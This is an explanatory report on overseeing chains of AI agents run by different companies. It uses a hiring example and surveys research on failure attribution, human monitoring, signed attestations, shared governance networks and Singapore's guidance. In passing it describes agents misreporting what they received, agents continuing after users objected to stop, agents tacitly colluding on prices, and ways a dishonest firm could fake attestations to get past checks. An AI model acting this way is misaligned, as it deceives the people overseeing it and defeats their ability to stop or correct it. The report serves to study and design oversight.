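Instructions also changed as agents passed work on. Price ceilings, limits on contract renewals and approval requirements got lost, or became narrower or broader. The applicant's request not to contact her employer disappeared this way between A and B in the hiring example, and the study suggests that such losses are a common error. A could reduce the risk by putting restrictions in a fixed field that B's software must copy, so that they don't depend on an agent's summary.

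Lead agents often submitted their work before others had replied, and more often in larger teams. One agent working on an antitrust case reported that an expert's report was "not provided", although another agent had it and the first had never asked for it. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that an outsider can't tell such a mistake from a deliberate lie without the logs of the agent's environment. The researchers had those logs, but a company that calls another company's agent would not.

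The scenarios were designed to find kinds of failure, so they don't show how often each kind happens in business. The agents could list other agents, send messages, wait for replies and submit a result, but they had no tool for cancelling work they had handed over. The study therefore didn't test how well an instruction to stop would pass from one agent to the next.

An older experiment did combine models from two developers, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 2 70B. Nugteren reports that the models produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when they worked together, and in under 3% when they worked separately. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the work as showing how an adversary can combine safe models for a harmful purpose, so it is better evidence about deliberate misuse than about accidents between companies' agents.

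### Finding the agent that caused a failure

After a bad result, somebody has to work out which agent went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could do this from the record of a failed job. They collected 184 failures from 127 groups of agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total identifying the agent and the step responsible, and were unsure about 15–30% of the cases they labelled.

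OpenAI's GPT-4o then tried to match the experts' answers. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole record at once. It was best at finding the exact step when it read one step at a time, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On the longest records, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy fell almost to zero.

Later methods are much better at finding where an error began. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces the error back through those links. In one example, an agent retrieves a correct table of films, a second agent overlooks an entry, and a later step gives the wrong total. Tracing the links back from the total identifies the second agent as the source of the error.

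In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much depends on the records. They collected 220 failures, with everything each agent had received and produced, then removed the inputs and the description of the system.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 184 natural failures | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, the same 184 failures | 72.3% | 52.7% |
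| Deng and colleagues, failures made by planting an error | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, 220 failures with full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, the same 220 with outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The highest scores come from an easier test collection, *Who&When Pro*. According to *ReCast* (2026), it consists of successful runs with an inserted error that makes them fail. The same recent model, reading the whole record at once, found the right step in 70% of these cases but only 18% of the natural failures. The 52.7% figure is therefore a better guide to what an investigator could expect, and it still means missing the exact step almost half the time.

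Nugteren doubts whether companies can trace shared failures, based on the 2025 figures, which are now out of date. The doubts still apply between companies, because the newer methods need records that A wouldn't have. Even the outputs-only test included every agent's output at every step, far more than A would see through A2A or could put in an incident report under the AI Act.

Better records also wouldn't settle what counts as the cause, because two research groups define it differently and a court might use neither definition. Suppose C's agent misreads a certificate, and B's agent, which is supposed to check C's findings, misses the mistake. Zhang and colleagues would blame C's agent, because they look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues would blame B's agent, because the failure was still avoidable until that agent missed the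 mistake.

### Whether people notice faults in time

Those methods work after a job has failed. To stop a fault, an overseer has to notice it while the agents are still working. Small studies suggest that people find this hard even when they can see the agent's actions.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to run three tasks at once with a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Participants could watch the browser, read a log of every step and take over. Of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or hit a technical fault, 16 ended with the wrong result. One participant believed there were three items in a shopping cart, as the log recorded, although the browser showed two.

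The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their judgements weren't meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A clearer report from B could have the same effect on A's recruiter.

Supervisors' confidence was also unreliable in a larger study, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but often didn't run the test that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks with hard-to-find defects as on tasks with easy-to-find ones. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, who judged the most severe kinds of failure to be the hardest to notice.

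People can supervise a group of agents for long periods under favourable conditions. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes one scientist directing a team of specialised agents at an X-ray facility for more than 50 hours over three sessions. Separate agents ran the instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next. Between 59% and 68% of error corrections involved more than one participant, human or agent, though these figures can't include errors that nobody noticed. The scientist could also message any agent directly, whereas A's recruiter can't message C's agent.

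Many companies limit the problem by keeping their agents' runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. But if one of those steps is a request to another company's agent, that agent may take hundreds of steps before the first company's overseer looks again.

Automatic alarms could shorten the wait, but their reliability varies with the type of job. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored methods that predict from a partial record whether a run will fail. Given one run that would fail and one that would succeed, the best method picked out the failure about 82% of the time for coding jobs and 65% for customer-service jobs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. An alarm at A would have less information, because its record wouldn't include B's steps.

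People who notice a fault can't always stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 cases of failure between people and agents. In 60 of them, people saw a problem but had no time to prevent the immediate harm. In another 42, an attempt to stop the agent or hand the work to a person failed, and in 25 of those the agent received the user's objection and continued anyway. A control that cuts off the agent's tools is therefore safer than a message asking it to stop.

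None of these studies measured how long a person takes to notice a fault in a group of agents and halt the group, and there appears to be no published test that does. Three firms, A, B and C, could run one without sharing customer data by having their agents check an invented applicant. They would plant an error in C's agent, give A's overseer only the information A normally receives, and measure the time until C's agent stopped. Repeating the test with B's logs open to the overseer would show how much the missing information delays the stop.

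## Two proposals for carrying oversight across company boundaries

In most of those experiments, the researchers could read every agent's records. A's recruiter can't do that, and A has no contract entitling it to see C's records. Tomašev and colleagues propose that A check how well B supervises C, but nobody has tested this design between companies. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they describe options for rules and technical systems that all three firms would share, some of which are already in use elsewhere.

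### How B would vouch for C

Tomašev and colleagues doubt that A can watch C directly. A and C have no contract, they may use different monitoring systems, and B may not want to tell A who its supplier is. Tomašev's group proposes that B watch C and send A an attestation, a signed statement that A can check. A then monitors B's ability to monitor C.

In the hiring chain, C's agent examines the scan of the degree certificate and signs its finding. B's agent checks the finding and writes a short report on C's performance. The paper's example report lists the subtask as complete, with a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used. B signs the report and includes it in its next scheduled update to A. When the whole background check is finished, B also hands over C's signed attestation.

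A verifies the result by first checking B's own work, such as the replies from former employers, and then using C's attestation to check that B verified C's work properly. An outside body would certify B's monitoring process to give A a reason to trust B's checking.

| Document | Who signs it | What A can establish | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding on the certificate | C | C made this finding, and nobody has altered it | That the degree is genuine |
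| Report on C's performance | B | B made this assessment of C | That the assessment is right |
| Certification of B's monitoring | An outside body | The body approved B's process | That B followed it for this applicant |

A can't tell from the quality score whether a particular finding is right. Suppose B tests C's agent on 100 certificates whose status B knows, and the agent gets 87 right. If real certificates resemble the test set, about 13 in every 100 findings will be wrong, and this applicant's could be one of them.

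A also learns about C only when B reports. If B sends updates on the hour, the recruiter may not learn of a 10:05 failure until 11:00, and she still can't stop C's agent herself.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a separate safeguard for long chains, called a liability firebreak. At agreed points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person at the start for new authority. B's agent would face this choice before sending the scan to C. The recruiter would have a chance to prevent harm only if the agent stopped, but B may well prefer to accept liability if waiting for her costs more than paying the occasional claim.

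### If B is mistaken or dishonest

Suppose the certificate is forged, C's agent misses the forgery and B's agent accepts the finding. Every signature is valid, so A's checks pass and the applicant moves up the list. If A suffers a loss, it claims from B under their contract. B can't excuse itself by blaming C, but it can claim from C in turn. The GDPR already makes B liable to A for C's failures when B acts as A's processor, but only for data protection duties, whereas this rule would cover the whole job.

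Tomašev and colleagues propose backing B's promise with money. Before starting, B would deposit a stake in a smart contract, a program that makes payments when set conditions are met. A could challenge the result within a fixed period by depositing a matching sum. If software couldn't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents would decide who gets the money. An error discovered after the deadline would still lower B's reputation score.

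The stakes may be too small to change anyone's behaviour. A sample bid in the paper, meant to show the format, prices a job at about $5 with a bond of 50 cents. A background-check company wouldn't hire another reviewer to protect 50 cents. None of the money would go to an honest applicant who lost the job to the forger.

A dishonest B could sign a good score without having checked C. It couldn't forge C's finding without C's signing key, but it could leave C out and present the finding as its own. It could also invent a document-checking company, register an agent in that company's name and sign for both. Reid and colleagues cite Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, where researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. A therefore can't rely much on a signature unless somebody has verified who holds the key.

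C could sometimes supply stronger evidence than a signature. It could use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had run a particular program correctly on the scan, without revealing the scan. This would catch a company that charged for a check it never ran, but a forgery could still get through if the program was unable to recognise it.

A2A had no standard place for any of this evidence when Tomašev and colleagues wrote in February 2026. They suggest adding a field to each task that lists the proof A requires. B's agent would have to decline the task if it couldn't supply that proof, so A would find out before sending the applicant's file.

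Whoever exposes a dishonest agent will want its credentials revoked, its payments frozen and other firms warned, all along the chain. But A's contract with B doesn't give A the power to impose these measures on firms it has never dealt with.

### Three tiers of common rules

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents that interact.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Why one party trusts another | Example |
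|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, for all the agents | It deployed them itself | A company's IT help-desk agents |
| Federated governance | Several organisations together, or one operator whose terms they accept | The shared rules bind them all | Sellers' pricing agents in an online marketplace |
| Open environments | Nobody | They can verify a claim, or they don't trust it | An agent that deals with strangers on the web |

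They compare the middle tier to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries work within a framework set by the International Civil Aviation Organization.

A company's tier depends on where it uses its agents, not on how capable they are. A and B could be in the federated tier if their contract covers how their agents behave. Once B's agent picks C from an Agent Card, the chain extends into the open tier, where Reid and colleagues advise firms to treat every outside agent as possibly hostile. A firm can restrict its agent to narrow tasks. It can also have the agent seek partners that follow the same voluntary standards on identity and reputation, but the systems needed for this are mostly immature.

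All three firms would have to accept the same rules to bring the whole chain into the federated tier. For example, employers, background-check companies and document checkers could form a hiring network. Members would sign an agreement on duties, liability and disputes, and their agents would work through shared technical systems.

### What a hiring network would run, and who would pay

Reid and colleagues describe five measures that would help such a network with oversight.

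With **signed log segments**, each firm keeps its own log and signs the part that covers its agents' actions. An investigator can then join the parts and follow the applicant's file from A to B to C. B's signature commits B to its account of what its agent did, but doesn't prove that the account is true.

**Shared identity.** Every agent is tied to a company or person, and any member can check that link. Without this, the joined log might lead to an agent that belongs to no member.

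In **joint testing**, members run their agents together in a test environment that resembles real use. If A has no such environment, it can build stand-ins for B's and C's agents, but the results depend on A's guesses about how those agents work.

**Incident reporting.** A member that discovers a failure has to tell the others. The members also agree in advance on a joint response to data leaks.

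**Population-level monitoring.** The network combines data from all members' agents and looks for patterns that no single member could detect. A suspicious pattern could trigger a circuit breaker.

Reid and colleagues explain which of these a firm can do alone and which need the shared framework, but they say little about money, so the last column of this table shows what seems likely based on who would do the work.

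| Measure | Who would run it | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| Signed log segments | Each firm signs its own part; the network joins them | Each firm for its own part; all members for the joining |
| Shared identity | The network, or an issuer it appoints | Members, through fees |
| Joint testing | The network hosts the tests; firms enter their agents | Members for the test environment; each firm for running its own agents |
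| Incident reporting | Each firm reports; the network passes reports on | Each firm, mainly in staff time |
| Population-level monitoring | The network | Members, through fees |

A marketplace operator could run all five and recover the cost from its commission. Public money is more likely to be needed where there is no operator. Reid and colleagues suggest a government-funded standards body for identity in the open tier. It would be modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites, but no organisation had taken on the equivalent job for agents.

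### When C's agent misreads a seal

Suppose C's agent doesn't recognise the seals that universities in one country use and marks their genuine certificates as possibly altered.

With attestations, C signs each wrong finding and B passes it on. B's quality score for C stays high if few of B's test certificates come from that country. A may keep rejecting good applicants for months. But when somebody finds the fault, A already holds C's signed findings, so it can list the affected applicants without waiting for B. Other employers that rely on C may hear nothing, because each firm has made promises only to its direct partners.

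The network has more chances to catch the error. A joint test could include certificates from many countries, and monitoring could reveal that C's agent flags one country's certificates far more often than other checkers do. C would have to report the fault to every member, and the joined logs would show whose applications it had affected. All of this depends on C being a member, and the comparison between checkers works only if someone thinks to sort the results by country.

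The network could suspend C, which would stop new requests from every member at once but might not halt jobs that C's agent had already accepted. Under the attestation design, A would have to ask B to stop using C, and every other employer would have to find out and do the same.

### When no agent has made a mistake

Agents can cause harm together even when none of them is faulty. Reid and colleagues give the example of retailers whose sales agents set prices in one online marketplace. Each agent observes that rivals match its price cuts and often follow its increases. Without communicating, the agents all settle on prices well above the competitive level.

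Background-check companies could fall into the same pattern. The signed logs would be accurate, and every attestation would be true because each company did the work it promised at the price it quoted. A would find nothing wrong with B, and B would find nothing wrong with C.

Simpler software may already have had this effect. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), who found that in markets with two or three competing stations, margins rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no explicit way to communicate.

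Reid and colleagues propose several defences against such collusion. In the retail example, the first is to monitor the agents' written reasoning. If this reveals the pattern, the sellers must tell the marketplace and withdraw their agents. If it doesn't, the marketplace can still notice the matching price rises through population-level monitoring and automatically suspend the agents involved. Automatic suspension may be too hasty. The operator should investigate first, because prices also rise together when every seller's costs go up, for instance after a model supplier raises its fees.

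The sellers gain from high prices, so they have little reason to monitor their own agents for collusion or to volunteer their data. Reid and colleagues would therefore make both the monitoring and the data sharing compulsory. The same incentive is a problem if the background-check companies run the network themselves, since they would be paying for a monitor to catch them. Either employers, who pay the inflated prices, would need a say in running the network, or an outsider would have to run it.

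Tomašev and colleagues also recognise that collusion and chain reactions can arise across a market. They suggest waiting periods before a task can go out to bidders again, and higher fees for agents that keep reassigning work. But some organisation has to impose those rules on the whole market, so their design also needs a shared body for this purpose.

| | Chain of attestations | Shared network |
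|---|---|---|
| What A's recruiter can see of C's work | What B reports, when B reports it | The joined records, as far as the network's rules allow |
| Who can stop C's agent | C; B can ask it to cancel | C; the network can cut off new requests |
| Who must act on a fault | C answers to B, and B to A | Every member, under the common agreement |
| How soon A learns of a fault | At B's next report, if B has noticed | When a member reports it, or a test or monitor detects it |
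| Harm from interaction alone | Doesn't appear in any attestation | May appear in the combined data |

### Objections to both designs

**Confidentiality.** When A receives an attestation signed by C, it learns that C exists, which B may regard as a trade secret. Tomašev and colleagues reply that a trusted service could pass on anonymised confirmations. That might work for a job that involves no personal data. In the hiring chain, B couldn't keep C anonymous, because under EU data protection guidance A should have the name of every company that processes the applicant's data on A's behalf.

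A network would collect far more, including records about applicants and about B's other customers. Reid and colleagues point to methods that let an agent prove a claim, such as having enough money, without revealing the details. They also cite a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns rather than customer data. They concede that agents can leak private information gradually over many messages, and that even a pattern of refusals can reveal information.

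Tomašev and colleagues accept that verification takes time and computing power. They would reserve the more demanding kinds for critical work and exempt short, low-risk tasks. They worry that safety could become a "luxury good", so they want a minimum standard for every user and compulsory checks for work such as handling financial transactions and health data. Otherwise, a firm that skipped the checks could undercut one that did them.

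Joint tests are expensive because each added agent multiplies the number of possible situations, and the same starting point can lead to different results. Reid and colleagues argue that shared systems will be cheaper to build now than after agents are operating at scale. Building early is reasonable if cross-company chains become common. But few firms were connecting their agents on purpose in mid-2026, so the first members would pay for systems with little to monitor.

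**Competition.** A document checker with no track record would struggle to win work under either design. Reid and colleagues describe how agents with a good reputation attract more work, which improves their reputation further even if they are no longer the best. Tomašev and colleagues would replace the single score with signed credentials for particular skills, so a newcomer could at least prove that it was good at one thing. A network would also make it easier for rivals to collude if they could see one another's prices and customers in the combined data, so the operator would have to keep the raw data from them.

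The new body running the network could read records from every member and shut a firm out of its market. If it had agents of its own, it might be tempted to use that power against competitors. Reid and colleagues treat a platform's own agents like those of any other participant, even though the platform writes the rules. They do want reputation systems to be open to audit. Suspended firms would also need a quick, independent appeal, because a small company might not survive a month without customers.

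Tomašev and colleagues prefer to avoid a single centre because they think a central registry of agents is unlikely to scale and a central coordinator creates a single point of failure. In their design, certifiers, dispute panels and several marketplaces would divide the power. This would prevent any one of them from shutting a firm out everywhere, but it would also mean that none could see the whole chain.

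### How Singapore divides responsibility

Until either system exists, a company that uses outside agents has to rely on its own contracts and choices. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published guidance for such companies in January 2026. The guidance is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

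IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes model developers, companies that provide agent systems, companies that provide tools, the organisation that deploys the agent, and its users. Under the framework, the deploying organisation stays accountable. It should settle in its contracts who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. It should also check whether an outside product gives it enough control, for example through a separate identity for each agent and logs of the tools it has used.

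A 20 May update to Singapore's framework separated the duties of companies that provide platforms from those of companies that build systems or apps on them. It also added the use of third-party agents to the factors that make a failure more likely, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

Under this guidance, A would answer for its use of B, much as a bank answers for its suppliers under DORA, though no supervisor would enforce this. The guidance gives A no rights over C. If an outside firm's controls are inadequate, IMDA advises the deploying organisation to find an alternative, do the work in-house or narrow what the agent does, for instance by restricting its access to sensitive data. If B couldn't show A what its agent does with a degree certificate, A could use B only to confirm the three past jobs and have A's own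 staff write to the university about the degree.
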